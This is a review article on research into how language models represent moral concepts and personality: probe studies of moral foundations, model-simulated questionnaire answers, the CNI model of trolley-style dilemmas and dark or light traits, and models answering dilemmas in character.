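Good predictions don't reveal whether a model distinguishes loyalty from fairness internally or just recognises that a sentence is about right and wrong. Researchers investigate this with linear probes. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers $h$, called activations. A probe multiplies each of these by a weight and adds up the results:

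$$z = w \cdot h + b$$

The researcher adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $z$ is high for sentences about, say, loyalty and low for neutral ones. If the probe also separates sentences that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain information about loyalty that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine between two probes' directions measures how similarly the model represents the two concepts.

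Two studies from 2026 looked for the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. Care, fairness and liberty form an "individualizing" group, which protects individuals, and the other three form a "binding" group, which holds communities together.

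In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of the six moral foundations on three base models from the research institute Ai2, the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 and OLMoE. The probes were trained on 240 pairs of sentences written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, each pairing a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length and topic. If the models represented only that a sentence was moral, the cosines between the six probe directions would be near 1. The average cosine was between about .22 and .27, compared with .013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So the models distinguish the foundations but also represent something they share, which Reblitz-Richardson notes could be emotional charge rather than morality.

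The foundations didn't fall into the theory's two groups. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups. But six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. The test therefore could not have confirmed the theory at the usual standard of one in twenty, and the mismatch is weak evidence against it. The dataset was also small, with only 64 training sentences to fit the 2,049 adjustable numbers in each probe for the one-billion-parameter model.

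The same study covered 300 moral dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction for a dilemma overlapped with the directions for its two foundations 2.7 times as much as with those for a mismatched pair, but most of the dilemma's direction was specific to the conflict. These models seem to represent the combination of care and authority as more than a mixture of the two.

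Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 larger models, all versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were post-trained. They computed each foundation's direction without training probes, as the difference between the model's average activations on short scenarios about that foundation and its average activations on short scenarios about other things. They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

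Yu and colleagues found that all five directions separated posts about the relevant foundation from posts about ordinary social norms in every base model, so this structure arises before post-training. Some separations were slight. In the weakest, a post about the foundation scored higher than a comparison post a little over 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Post-training had mixed effects. It made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B.

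Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations while the models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily in the expected direction as the added direction was made stronger. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the directions can affect what a model writes. The experiment also gave some indirect support to the theory's grouping, since strengthening the binding foundations made the models' political answers more conservative, and moral psychologists have found the same association in people.

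These results show that models distinguish kinds of moral concern. Only the shift in political answers is evidence about whether models also encode which people hold those concerns and how such people behave.

### Filling in questionnaires for real people

A more direct test is to give a model some facts about a person and ask what else is true of them. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used data from 816 Chinese participants who had completed a Big Five inventory and nine other questionnaires, on subjects including stress, anxiety, resilience and attitudes to risk. The researchers gave models one participant's 20 Big Five answers at a time and told them to play that person and answer the other questionnaires. The models included GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. None of the nine questionnaires measured moral character.

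Liu and colleagues then calculated how strongly the scales correlated in the models' answers and compared these correlations with the human ones. The two matched closely, and for Gemini the human correlations accounted for 92% of the variation in the simulated ones. A program that used only the similarity of the items' wording reached 52%, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the models do more than match words. That conclusion is a little too strong, because their comparison program was not trained on survey data. Such training greatly improved SurveyBot3000's accuracy, so a better program of the same kind might have come much closer to Gemini's result.

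The 92% figure describes a table of correlations, not the 816 individual people. Liu and colleagues chose this measure because Big Five answers contain limited information about, say, someone's attitude to risk, so no model could use them to predict an individual's other answers perfectly. But a model could get the whole table right and still be wrong in some respect about most participants.

Gemini's correlations were also too strong, by a factor of 1.42 on average, and every other model exaggerated too. Liu and colleagues explain this as the removal of noise. People misread items or stop paying attention, which weakens the correlations in human data, whereas a model answers like an ideally careful participant. They offer three pieces of evidence:

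- The models' answers to items on the same scale agreed with each other better than people's did (an average reliability of .87 against .75).
- Participants who had not rushed showed stronger correlations than the full sample, though only by a factor of 1.08.
- Adding random noise to one model's answers reduced its exaggeration from 1.55 to 1.12.

There is another explanation, which needs no careless participants. Suppose the Big Five scores together predict a scale $Y$ with a multiple correlation of $R$, and a model always answers with the best linear guess, $\hat{Y}$. The guess covaries with each trait $X_j$ exactly as the real scores do, but its standard deviation is only $R$ times as large. Therefore

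$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat{Y}, X_j) = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(Y, X_j)}{R}$$

With $R = .70$, every correlation grows by a factor of 1.43, close to Gemini's figure, though the true $R$ would differ from scale to scale. The trait-only program described earlier is the extreme case, where $R$ was .25 and a correlation of .25 became 1.00. This explanation also predicts that adding noise would weaken the exaggeration, so the noise experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It fits another finding by Liu and colleagues, that the models that exaggerated most were also the best at predicting individual scores. A forecaster should give the average loneliness of people with a certain set of Big Five scores, while a simulator should sometimes return a person with those scores who isn't lonely.

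Correcting the human correlations for measurement error can help separate the explanations. If models remove only noise, the exaggeration should disappear. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) made this correction in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire, and had the models use those answers to fill in six others. In models with at least seven billion parameters, the simulated correlations were still 1.19 to 1.39 times as strong as the corrected human ones. Hsu and colleagues note that Liu's team got a factor near 1.0 after a similar correction. The two studies used different models, scales and participants, so the disagreement remains unresolved. If Hsu and colleagues' result is more typical, large models leave out something stable about people as well as noise.

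Post-training seems to make this exaggeration worse. Before any correction, the base version of Llama 8B matched the size of the human correlations almost exactly (a factor of 1.00), while the post-trained version exaggerated them by a factor of 1.35. For Qwen 14B, the factor was 1.28 for the base version and 1.53 for the post-trained version. The smallest models produced correlations about half as strong as the human ones.

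Hsu and colleagues also used probes on the models' internals to predict students' scores on questionnaires the model hadn't been shown. The predictions were only rough. In the post-trained Llama 8B, they correlated with the actual scores at .29 on average. The researchers also found a direction for each of 16 traits and moods, and compared the similarities between directions with the correlations between the same traits and moods in people. The two matched fairly well in Qwen 14B after post-training (.66) but hardly at all in any of the seven base models (.14 at most). The base versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 14B still filled in the questionnaires quite well, and probes recovered similar information from them, so the method of finding directions may suit post-trained models better. If so, the result doesn't conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that base models already separate the moral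 foundations.

### Summaries and score sheets

The written reasoning of the models in Liu and colleagues' study shows how details about a person can get lost. The models typically condensed the 20 answers into a short description, such as somebody sensitive, imaginative and prone to worry, and then answered the new items from that description. The importance they gave each Big Five trait almost exactly matched its importance in a statistical model fitted to the human data (a correlation of .98), but for individual items within a trait, the agreement was only .21. Written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect how a model reached its answer. However, when Liu and colleagues gave models only the description, without the 20 answers, the simulated correlations remained about as strong, while predictions of individuals got somewhat worse.

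Two participants may have the same neuroticism score even though one has frequent mood swings and the other worries all the time. A model that reduces both to "emotionally unstable" will give them similar answers to all the other questions. This has little effect on the correlations between scales, because they are averaged over all participants.

Even a perfect table would have this limitation. A statistician who knows the averages and correlations of thirty traits can generate thousands of invented people with believable combinations of scores, but Vera and Tom could still have identical score sheets. The table also contains nothing about a real person who hasn't filled in the questionnaires, a limit of factor analysis that Abdurahman and colleagues (2023) point out. The researchers in a GPT-4 study covered by TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* similarly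 warn that predicting people's average answers to a questionnaire doesn't establish that the questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

A more detailed table would help somewhat. With separate entries for lying about expenses and lying to friends, it could record that people who do one seldom do the other, and people sampled from it would begin to have situation profiles. But every new kind of situation would need another entry and data on how it correlates with the others, and existing questionnaires mostly ask how people behave in general.

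## Dark and light traits in human moral judgment

A moral dilemma asks people what they would do in a particular situation. Psychologists have given dilemmas to many people whose traits they have also measured, and a language model simulating a psychopath or a humanist should give answers that match those of people with similar traits. The best-known result comes from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People high in psychopathy are more willing than others to sacrifice the one. Philosophers call this the utilitarian choice because it produces the best total outcome, but hardly anyone believes that psychopaths choose it because they care more about the five.

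### Three reasons to divert the trolley

Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, attribute the puzzle to the dilemma itself, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. One person might divert the trolley because five deaths are worse than one, another because they care little about the norm against killing, and a third because they prefer acting to doing nothing.

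Other versions of the dilemma can separate them. Someone who would also divert the trolley to save only one person isn't counting lives. Someone who refuses to act both when a norm forbids the action and when a norm requires it isn't following norms.

The CNI model, which Gawronski's team introduced in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017), uses four versions of every dilemma. In two, a norm forbids the action because it would cause harm. In the other two, a norm requires the action because it would stop someone else from causing the same harm. Within each pair, the benefits of acting are greater than the downsides in one version and smaller in the other. The original set has six dilemmas, including one about police officers who could torture a suspect.

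The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability $C$, the consequences decide. If they don't, the norm decides with probability $N$. If neither decides, the person does nothing with probability $I$ and acts with probability $1-I$. The chance of acting for neither reason is therefore

$$g = (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

The probability of acting is the sum of the probabilities of the routes that lead to action. In the first version below, for example, the consequences favour acting and the norm forbids it, so a person acts either because of the consequences ($C$) or for neither reason ($g$).

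| Version, with the torture dilemma as the example | Probability of acting | Low psychopathy | High psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture a suspect to find kidnapped children | $C + g$ | 46% | 54% |
| Torture a suspect to find stolen paintings | $g$ | 19% | 41% |
| Stop a partner's torture over stolen paintings | $C + (1-C)N + g$ | 72% | 54% |
| Stop a partner's torture over kidnapped children | $(1-C)N + g$ | 45% | 41% |

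The percentages come from putting estimates from one of the 2017 studies into the equations, and they cover all six dilemmas rather than torture alone. The study compared people who scored low on psychopathy with people who scored in the top quarter of a larger sample. The low scorers had estimates of $C = .27$, $N = .36$ and $I = .59$, so $g = .73 \times .64 \times .41 = .19$ and the probability in the first version is .27 + .19 = .46. The high scorers had estimates of $C = .13$, $N = .00$ and $I = .53$, so $g = .87 \times 1 \times .47 = .41$ and the probability in the first version is .13 + .41 = .54.

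A traditional trolley study includes only the first version, where the high scorers look more utilitarian. But they are about half as sensitive to consequences as the low scorers. They choose harm more often when it does some good because they choose harm more often in general, including for the sake of some paintings. Their answers do not depend on whether the action causes harm or prevents it.

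The weaker sensitivity to norms is the most reliable of these differences. In a companion study, $N$ was .12 for high scorers and .25 for low scorers, while the differences in $C$ and $I$ could have been due to chance. In a later sample of 443 people, psychopathy was again reliably associated with lower $N$ but not with $C$ or $I$. Gawronski and colleagues cite work by Luke and Gawronski suggesting that people high in psychopathy partly misjudge what society considers wrong, and partly know it but don't care. People who score higher in Honesty-Humility, by contrast, are more sensitive to norms.

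The results on $I$ may be weak partly because $I$ is hard to measure. Gawronski and colleagues estimated the parameters from two halves of a longer test and calculated the reliability of the whole test as .65 for $C$, .67 for $N$ and only .35 for $I$. Even with a perfect measure of a trait, a reliability of .35 would make the observed correlation between the trait and $I$ about 40% smaller than the true one.

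### Disputes over the model

In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) object that the four versions differ in more ways than the model allows. The norm against killing is much stronger than the norm requiring you to stop someone else from killing. Overruling a colleague also has consequences of its own, such as retaliation or weaker lines of authority.

Gawronski and colleagues agree that the two norms differ in strength, but they say the model can capture this through the difference between $N$ and $I$. Suppose consequences determine people's choices with probability .20, the norm against harming with probability .50 and the norm requiring intervention with probability .10, and that people have no general preference between acting and not acting ($I = .50$). They will then act in 40%, 20%, 64% and 44% of cases, in the order of the table. The standard model fits these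 figures perfectly with $C = .20$, $N = .30$ and $I = .64$, so a researcher using it would report a preference for inaction that these people do not have.

So a high $I$ doesn't show that somebody is passive. Gawronski and colleagues accept that it could reflect an aversion to causing harm, and they now treat $I$ as a description of behaviour that doesn't imply a particular cause. Baron and Goodwin regard that aversion as a moral norm in its own right, "first, do no harm". The remaining disagreement on this point is mostly about what to call $I$.

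Their other objection, that some participants may have seen the dilemmas differently from the researchers, is harder to answer. In the second and third versions, norms and consequences favour the same answer, yet about 30% of answers in one of the original studies went against both. Baron and Goodwin asked 100 people which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. For two of the original dilemmas, between 26% and 40% of answers went against both as the researchers had classified them, but only 4% to 9% did by the participants' own classification. In a dilemma about a student with a contagious virus, for instance, some participants wanted to keep her in quarantine, which wasn't one of the options.

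The model can estimate $I$ only if some people give these contrary answers. If nobody did, the probability of acting would be 0 in the second version and 1 in the third. That requires $(1-C)(1-N) = 0$, so no answers would depend on $I$.

Gawronski and colleagues reply that people can follow a norm without consciously thinking of it, and that it matters only whether they answer as if they accepted the researchers' classification. As evidence, they report that the model fitted the data in 21 of their 23 published studies, and that $N$ was above zero in every group except the people high in psychopathy. They dropped one dilemma, about paying a ransom for a kidnapped journalist, because the norm made no difference to the answers in six of the eight original studies and had the opposite effect in the other two. Without it, 23 of the 24 comparisons between groups came out the same.

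The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model fits whenever consequences matter equally under both kinds of norm. In the table, the first row minus the second equals $C$, and so does the third minus the fourth. This is also true in the invented case, where the model is wrong. Individual dilemmas do not always meet this condition. In the first of the original studies, with about 200 participants, higher benefits made people 49 percentage points more willing to torture but only 24 points more willing to stop a partner's torture. Averaging over dilemmas can hide such differences.

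In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested the assumption that $C$ and $N$ stay the same across versions of a dilemma. Two possible answers to each of four versions give only four independent percentages, too few to estimate separate values for each version. They therefore let 486 participants skip a dilemma, which doubled the number of percentages. Both parameters varied between versions, and a second experiment gave the same result. They also found that differences in psychopathy completely accounted for the link between gender and the CNI parameters. Their newer model, in *Norm conflicts and morality* (2026), also covers people who feel torn between norms and consequences.

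Baron and Goodwin's work raises the possibility that some groups pay less attention, which could undermine the result for psychopathy. But people who answer at random reduce the effects of norms and consequences by the same proportion. The high scorers' $C$ was about half that of the low scorers, so inattention should also have halved the effect of norms, from 26 percentage points to about 13. Inattention alone doesn't explain why the estimated effect was zero, though people high in psychopathy may also disagree with the researchers about what the norms are.

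Researchers can compare the four percentages for simulated characters directly with those for real people, dilemma by dilemma, without settling the dispute over what $C$, $N$ and $I$ measure.

### Seven traits in one study

*Associations of Aversive ('dark') Traits and Affiliative ('light') Traits with Moral-Dilemma Judgments* (2024) applied the CNI model to the whole Dark Tetrad and Light Triad. The researchers registered their plan in advance, but the study was exploratory and did not test predictions. People with higher total Dark Tetrad scores were less sensitive to norms, and people with higher total Light Triad scores were more sensitive.

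Of the seven individual traits, only sadism predicted dilemma judgments. It was associated with lower sensitivity to norms but, surprisingly, higher sensitivity to consequences. In the psychopathy studies, high scorers tended to be less sensitive to consequences, if they differed at all.

It's too early to rely on the sadism result, because seven traits and three parameters make 21 possible associations, and about one of them would reach the usual significance threshold by chance. If it holds up, it would make a good test of discriminant validity, since a model that encodes only that dark traits are bad would not produce it. The link between the total scores and norms is a safer result to test models against, and it fits the earlier findings on psychopathy.

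### Sharing, lying and six trolleys

Dickinson (2023), in *Dark versus Light Personality Types and Moral Choice*, measured the same seven traits in 2,463 people from the United States and Britain and gave them three tasks. In the first, they chose between ways of dividing money with another person. Dickinson converted their choices to an angle, where 0° means a person cares only about their own payment and 45° means they give both payments equal weight. The angle was about 6° lower for each extra point on the Dark Tetrad's five-point scale and about 6° higher for each extra point on the Light Triad. All four dark traits were associated with a lower angle, and all three light traits with a higher one.

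In the second task, people could earn money by lying. They flipped a coin ten times in private and received 15 cents for every head they reported. People reported about 0.2 more heads for each additional point on the Dark Tetrad, while light traits made no reliable difference. So kindness, as the Light Triad measures it, isn't simply the absence of dark traits.

These associations are weak. On their own, the dark traits other than sadism explained about 5% of the variation in sharing and 0.7% of the variation in reported heads, or correlations of about .23 and .08. The second figure is low partly because of luck, since the number of heads in ten honest flips has a standard deviation of 1.6. Still, a simulation in which every dark character reports ten heads and every light one reports five would badly misrepresent people.

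The third task was a set of six trolley problems. In two, the side track was empty, so pulling the lever saved one or five people and killed no one. Dickinson calls not pulling the lever in these cases an immoral omission. In two others, pulling the lever killed as many people as it saved. He counts this as an immoral act because it makes the person directly responsible for deaths without reducing the number of deaths. The remaining two were standard dilemmas, in which pulling the lever killed one person to save five or two.

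Dark traits didn't predict utilitarian choices, even in the standard dilemmas, and people with lighter personalities made slightly more utilitarian choices. This conflicts with the older finding on psychopathy, so a simulation shouldn't automatically make dark characters more willing to sacrifice one person for five. Dark traits did predict immoral choices. All four dark traits were associated with pulling the lever for no gain, but only psychopathy and sadism were associated with letting people die when the side track was empty. Humanism and faith in humanity were associated with fewer such omissions.

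Even these patterns may not hold in every country. When Dickinson analyzed the countries separately, the American participants accounted for the significant results on sharing, coin flips and the link between sadism and immoral trolley choices. People who made immoral trolley choices also didn't report more heads than others, so their hypothetical choices didn't predict their choices with money at stake.

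### How distinct the dark traits are

In Dickinson's sharing task, a single score for darkness would have predicted the direction of every dark trait's effect. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed in 2018 that such a score reflects a real common core of the dark traits, called D. They define D as a general tendency to put one's own benefit first while ignoring, accepting or even seeking harm to others, and to hold beliefs that justify doing so. They see each dark trait as a mixture of D and something specific to that trait.

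D would explain why total scores sometimes predict moral choices when individual traits don't. Suppose that some behaviour depends on D alone, that trait $j$ correlates with D at $\lambda_j$, and that D correlates with the behaviour at $\rho$. Then

$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{trait}_j, \text{behaviour}) = \lambda_j\,\rho$$

If $\rho = -.30$ and $\lambda$ is .8 for Machiavellianism and psychopathy and .5 for narcissism (all invented figures), the three traits would correlate with the behaviour at −.24, −.24 and −.15. If a researcher enters all the traits into one analysis, it divides D's effect among them, so each may look unimportant.

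There is good evidence for D in decisions about sharing. In a large community sample of German adults, several hundred comparisons between statistical models showed that specific dark traits added nothing meaningful to D in explaining how people weighed their own interests against others'. But those decisions are about selfishness, which D mainly describes. People with different dark traits could share money in the same way and still differ in how they lie, or in whether they would hurt somebody at a cost to themselves.

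Machiavellianism and psychopathy are the hardest pair to separate. In theory only psychopaths are impulsive, but in 2017 Joshua Miller, Donald Lynam and colleagues argued that people who score high on the usual Machiavellianism inventories are often impulsive too. Others think the distinction is sound but the inventories are flawed, and newer inventories include planning and self-control.

A language model that simulates a Machiavellian as a cool, patient schemer would match the theory, but it might not match the people who score high on the standard inventories. The difference may hardly show in a one-off dilemma, because patience helps only when there will be a later opportunity to act.

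If simulated Machiavellians and psychopaths gave similar answers to dilemmas, the similarity would therefore be accurate. Narcissism is less consistently linked to immoral behaviour than the other dark traits, as Dickinson notes in his review of earlier work. In his trolley problems, sadism was associated with leaving people to die even though the other track was empty, but narcissism wasn't. A simulation that gave narcissists and sadists the same answers to those problems would miss a difference found in people.

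## Language models answering moral dilemmas in character

People with stronger dark traits tend to respond slightly less to moral norms. Three studies have tested whether language models reproduce such links. In each, researchers gave moral dilemmas to people whose traits they measured and to models playing characters with similar traits.

### Three experiments

In a study in *Ethics & Behavior*, Wubuli's team measured the Dark Tetrad and the Light Triad in 404 people in China and used the CNI model to score their choices in moral dilemmas. The team also collected 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, which answered the same dilemmas in character, for instance as a strong Machiavellian or a deeply humane person. In the prompts, the team explained how each trait differs from the others. This account relies on Kaufman's essay for Beautiful Minds, which describes the results in words and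 gives no estimates for individual traits.

In *When AI “possesses” personality*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) used eight traits from research on good and evil character in Chinese culture. The good traits, with their names shortened here, are conscientiousness, altruism, kindness and tolerance, and the evil ones are cruelty, hypocrisy, slander and disloyalty. Each prompt defined either the four good traits or the four evil ones and set each trait to high or low, so a character could be cruel but sincere. GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 each played 208 characters with good-trait prompts and 208 with evil-trait prompts, or 13 for each of the 16 combinations of high and low. The human sample had 370 people.

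In this design, traits such as cruelty and hypocrisy are each low in half of the characters in an "evil" sample, so the sample's average doesn't describe an evil character.

Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 one-sentence prompts describing a character high or low in one of the six HEXACO traits. The high prompts list qualities the character has, as in the honesty prompt described earlier, and the low prompts negate them. Each prompt had male, female and neutral forms. A preprint of the study, *Anthropomorphized Alignment of Large Language Models and Its Impact on Moral Judgment* (2026), describes the 60 dilemmas, in which the character can sacrifice one person to save several. The death is a side effect of the rescue in half of the dilemmas and the means of it in the other half. The character's own life is also at stake in half of each kind. Each model answered every dilemma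 under every prompt in a separate conversation, which made 6,480 conversations. For comparison, 215 Chinese adults answered the same dilemmas and filled in a HEXACO inventory a day later. Li's team compared the people in the top 27% on each trait with those in the bottom 27%.

### Scores for a single character

Jiao and colleagues needed scores for each character, so that they could correlate them with traits. They cite a method by Liu and Liao, the CAN algorithm, which gets such scores by subtraction. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates of acting when a norm forbids the harmful action, first with benefits that outweigh the costs and then with benefits that don't. Let $p_3$ and $p_4$ be the corresponding rates when a norm requires the character to prevent the harm. The averages that Jiao and colleagues report are consistent with these formulas:

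$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_1 - p_2) + (p_3 - p_4)\right]$$

$$N = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_3 - p_1) + (p_4 - p_2)\right]$$

$$A = \tfrac{1}{4}(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4), \qquad U = p_1$$

$C$ is the increase in the rate of acting due to better consequences, and $N$ is the increase due to the norm. $A$ is the overall rate of acting. $U$, the utilitarian score, is the rate of acting in the kind of dilemma that traditional trolley studies use.

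These scores differ from the CNI parameters, though they share letters. In the CNI model, $N$ is the probability that the norm determines the answer when consequences don't. If that model is correct, the CAN $N$ score equals $(1-C)$ times the CNI $N$ parameter, so the low-psychopathy group described earlier, with a CNI value of .36, would get a CAN score of .26. Unlike a probability, the CAN score can also be negative, as it is for a character who readily tortures suspects but won't stop a colleague from doing so. The CAN score $A$ counts every action, whereas the CNI parameter $I$ covers only the answers that neither consequences nor norms determine.

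Solving the four equations for the published averages gives approximate rates of acting for each sample.

| Version | People | GPT-4, good traits | GPT-4, evil traits | ERNIE 4.0, good traits | ERNIE 4.0, evil traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm forbidden, benefits large | 41% | 36% | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| Harm forbidden, benefits small | 22% | 17% | 52% | 3% | 1% |
| Prevention required, benefits large | 71% | 76% | 51% | 100% | 99% |
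| Prevention required, benefits small | 54% | 55% | 30% | 41% | 40% |

Jiao and colleagues found no reliable difference between people and GPT-4's characters with good-trait prompts on any of the four scores in this table. But the similarity is a coincidence of averaging two very different groups of characters. The correlation between conscientiousness and $N$ in this sample implies an average $N$ of about .73 for the highly conscientious characters and .05 for the others, compared with a human average of .31.

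### Direction

Dark prompts lowered norm sensitivity in Wubuli's models and light prompts raised it, matching the direction of the traits' associations in people. Among the human participants, Machiavellianism and sadism were associated with lower norm sensitivity and Kantianism with higher. *Associations of Aversive (‘dark’) Traits and Affiliative (‘light’) Traits with Moral-Dilemma Judgments* also found that sadism predicted lower norm sensitivity, the only dark trait to do so in that study.

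People with more faith in humanity were more willing to act. Kaufman finds this natural, because someone who trusts others is more likely to step in. The models' light characters were too similar to reproduce a tendency specific to one light trait.

GPT-4 also did well on norm sensitivity in Jiao's study. The table shows how each trait correlated with $N$.

| Trait | People | GPT-4 | ERNIE 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
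| Conscientiousness | .19 | .63 | .14 |
| Altruism | .08 | .13 | .14 |
| Kindness | .07 | .26 | .15 |
| Tolerance | .01 | .29 | .00 |
| Cruelty | −.24 | −.61 | −.03 |
| Hypocrisy | −.11 | −.13 | −.03 |
| Slander | −.22 | −.41 | .07 |
| Disloyalty | −.22 | −.25 | .07 |

All eight of GPT-4's correlations have the same sign as the human ones, although three of the human ones are too close to zero for the matching signs to mean much. GPT-4 also produced correlations that were near zero in people. Its cruel characters acted more often overall (a correlation of .49 with $A$, against .03 in people), and its conscientious characters cared less about consequences (−.45 with $C$, against −.07). In people, tolerance and altruism were the good traits that went with lower sensitivity to consequences.

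A program that only classified traits as good or bad would get the norm results right. Li's study is a harder test because it includes traits like extraversion, whose effect on a trolley problem isn't obvious. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the high group chose to sacrifice one person than the low group did. Emotionality, a HEXACO trait, covers anxiety, fearfulness and sentimentality.

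| Trait | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | ERNIE 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | −6 | −72 | −84 | −55 |
| Agreeableness | +10 | −68 | −59 | −42 |
| Conscientiousness | +5 | −21 | −9 | −16 |
| Extraversion | +15 | +30 | +15 | 0 |
| Openness | +17 | −1 | −15 | +24 |
| Emotionality | +3 | +15 | −18 | +31 |

Li's team found a significant difference in people for every trait except emotionality, which leaves fifteen comparisons across the three models. The models matched the human direction in six, reversed it in seven and showed no significant difference in two. Honesty-humility was the only trait on which all three models matched the human direction. All three reversed it for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

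Li and colleagues predicted that Honesty-Humility, agreeableness and conscientiousness would each make people and models less willing to sacrifice someone. The prediction held for the models but not for the people. One would expect this if the models had learned what people believe about agreeable characters, for example that gentle people don't kill, instead of how agreeable people answer these dilemmas.

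The human results are less certain than they look. Li's team averaged the answers to each dilemma and used the 60 dilemmas as the sample, so their significance tests show that a difference holds across dilemmas but not that it would hold with other people. Each group contained about 58 people. If individuals' overall rates have a standard deviation of 20 points (a guess based on the spread of $U$ in Jiao's sample), the difference between two such groups has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The differences for Honesty-Humility (6 points) and conscientiousness (5 points) could therefore be due to who happened to take part. The 10-point difference for agreeableness is harder to explain this way, so it is the best evidence of a real reversal. Earlier studies cited in the preprint support the agreement on Honesty-Humility.

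The preprint nonetheless concludes that people and models share a moral logic based on these three traits. This seems wrong, given that two of the three had opposite effects. The team also proposes using such prompts to make models less willing to sacrifice people. This proposal doesn't depend on the conclusion, because the prompts had that effect whether or not agreeable humans behave the same way.

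Kaufman thinks models could help researchers make a rough guess about the direction of an effect before they collect human data. Li's results suggest this would work for traits with an obvious moral meaning, but researchers need the least help with those.

### Size and spread

According to Kaufman, the dark characters in Wubuli's study had a norm sensitivity close to zero, in a "flat, absolute way that no actual human being does". This claim is too strong for psychopathy, since one of the 2017 CNI studies also estimated a norm sensitivity of zero for real people high in psychopathy. A simulated psychopath who ignores norms is therefore extreme but within the range found in groups of real people. A simulated narcissist who ignores them is much less realistic, since narcissism alone didn't predict norm sensitivity in the 2024 study of the seven traits.

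An estimate of zero is also ambiguous because the CNI parameter can't go below zero, so a character who is indifferent to norms and one who deliberately violates them may both score zero. GPT-4's cruel characters in Jiao's study seem to violate norms deliberately. The correlation of −.61 implies an average $N$ of about −.6 for characters high in cruelty and about +.2 for the rest. A score of −.6 is nearly three standard deviations below the human average and means that a character is 60 percentage points more likely to act when acting causes the harm than when acting prevents it. Wubuli's dark characters may have been just as inclined to violate norms, and their rates of acting in the four versions would show whether they were.

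Jiao's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much GPT-4 exaggerates the correlations between traits and $N$. Conscientiousness correlated with $N$ at .19 in people and .63 in GPT-4. For cruelty, the correlation was −.24 in people, measured by the total evil score, and −.61 in GPT-4.

Part of the gap comes from prompting for extremes, and GPT-4's questionnaire answers indicate how extreme its characters were. On a five-point scale, its highly conscientious characters scored 4.95 and its unconscientious ones 1.99, about 4.2 human standard deviations apart. In people, one standard deviation of conscientiousness goes with a change of about .06 in $N$ (the correlation of .19 times the standard deviation of .33). If the human trend is a straight line, 4.2 standard deviations would give a difference of .26, but GPT-4's difference was .68. The same calculation for cruelty gives .27 for people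 and .77 for GPT-4. Even after allowing for the extreme prompts, GPT-4 exaggerated the differences by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

The exaggeration in Li's study was much larger. GPT-4's dishonest characters sacrificed the one person 97% of the time and its honest ones 13%, compared with 51% and 45% for people. The human figures come from the top and bottom 27% on the trait, who are on average about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean. If the human trend were linear, even people three standard deviations above and below the mean would differ by only about 15 points, compared with GPT-4's 84. ERNIE 3.5's dishonest characters sacrificed the one person in all 60 dilemmas and in all three versions of the prompt.

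ERNIE 4.0 had the opposite problem in Jiao's study. Its questionnaire answers followed the prompts closely. On the slander scale, for example, its characters scored 4.63 when the prompt set slander high and 1.79 when it set slander low. But none of the four evil traits correlated with any dilemma score by more than .07 in either direction. Three of the good traits' correlations with $N$ were about .15, but each amounts to a change in $N$ of only about .02.

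The near-zero correlations and the small spread show that the prompts had little effect on ERNIE's answers to the dilemmas. The similarity between its good-trait and evil-trait averages would not be enough to show this, because both samples mix high and low prompts. The standard deviation of $N$ was about .07 for ERNIE's characters and .33 for people. When norms and consequences favoured the same answer, nearly every cruel or kind character gave it, and nearly every character chose the sacrifice in about two-thirds of the traditional dilemmas. It isn't clear why the prompts lost their effect when the task changed.

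ERNIE 3.5 did almost the reverse in Li's study. Its supposedly dishonest characters made the most extreme choices of all, yet they rated themselves 3.68 out of 5 on Honesty-Humility, not significantly lower than its honest characters, at 4.21. A dishonest character might claim to be honest, which could explain the high self-ratings.

GPT-4's characters varied more than people do, with standard deviations in $N$ of .54 and .63. Putting saints and villains in one sample would produce a large spread by itself, so this variation isn't a sign of individuality.

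### Telling the traits apart

The models in Wubuli's study gave practically the same pattern of answers for all four dark traits, and the three light traits were just as hard to tell apart from one another. This is the most damaging result for the claim that language models encode the statistical regularities of moral character. The prompts had explained how the traits differ, so a lack of information can't be the reason. Wubuli's team concludes that the models have only a preliminary ability to simulate personality.

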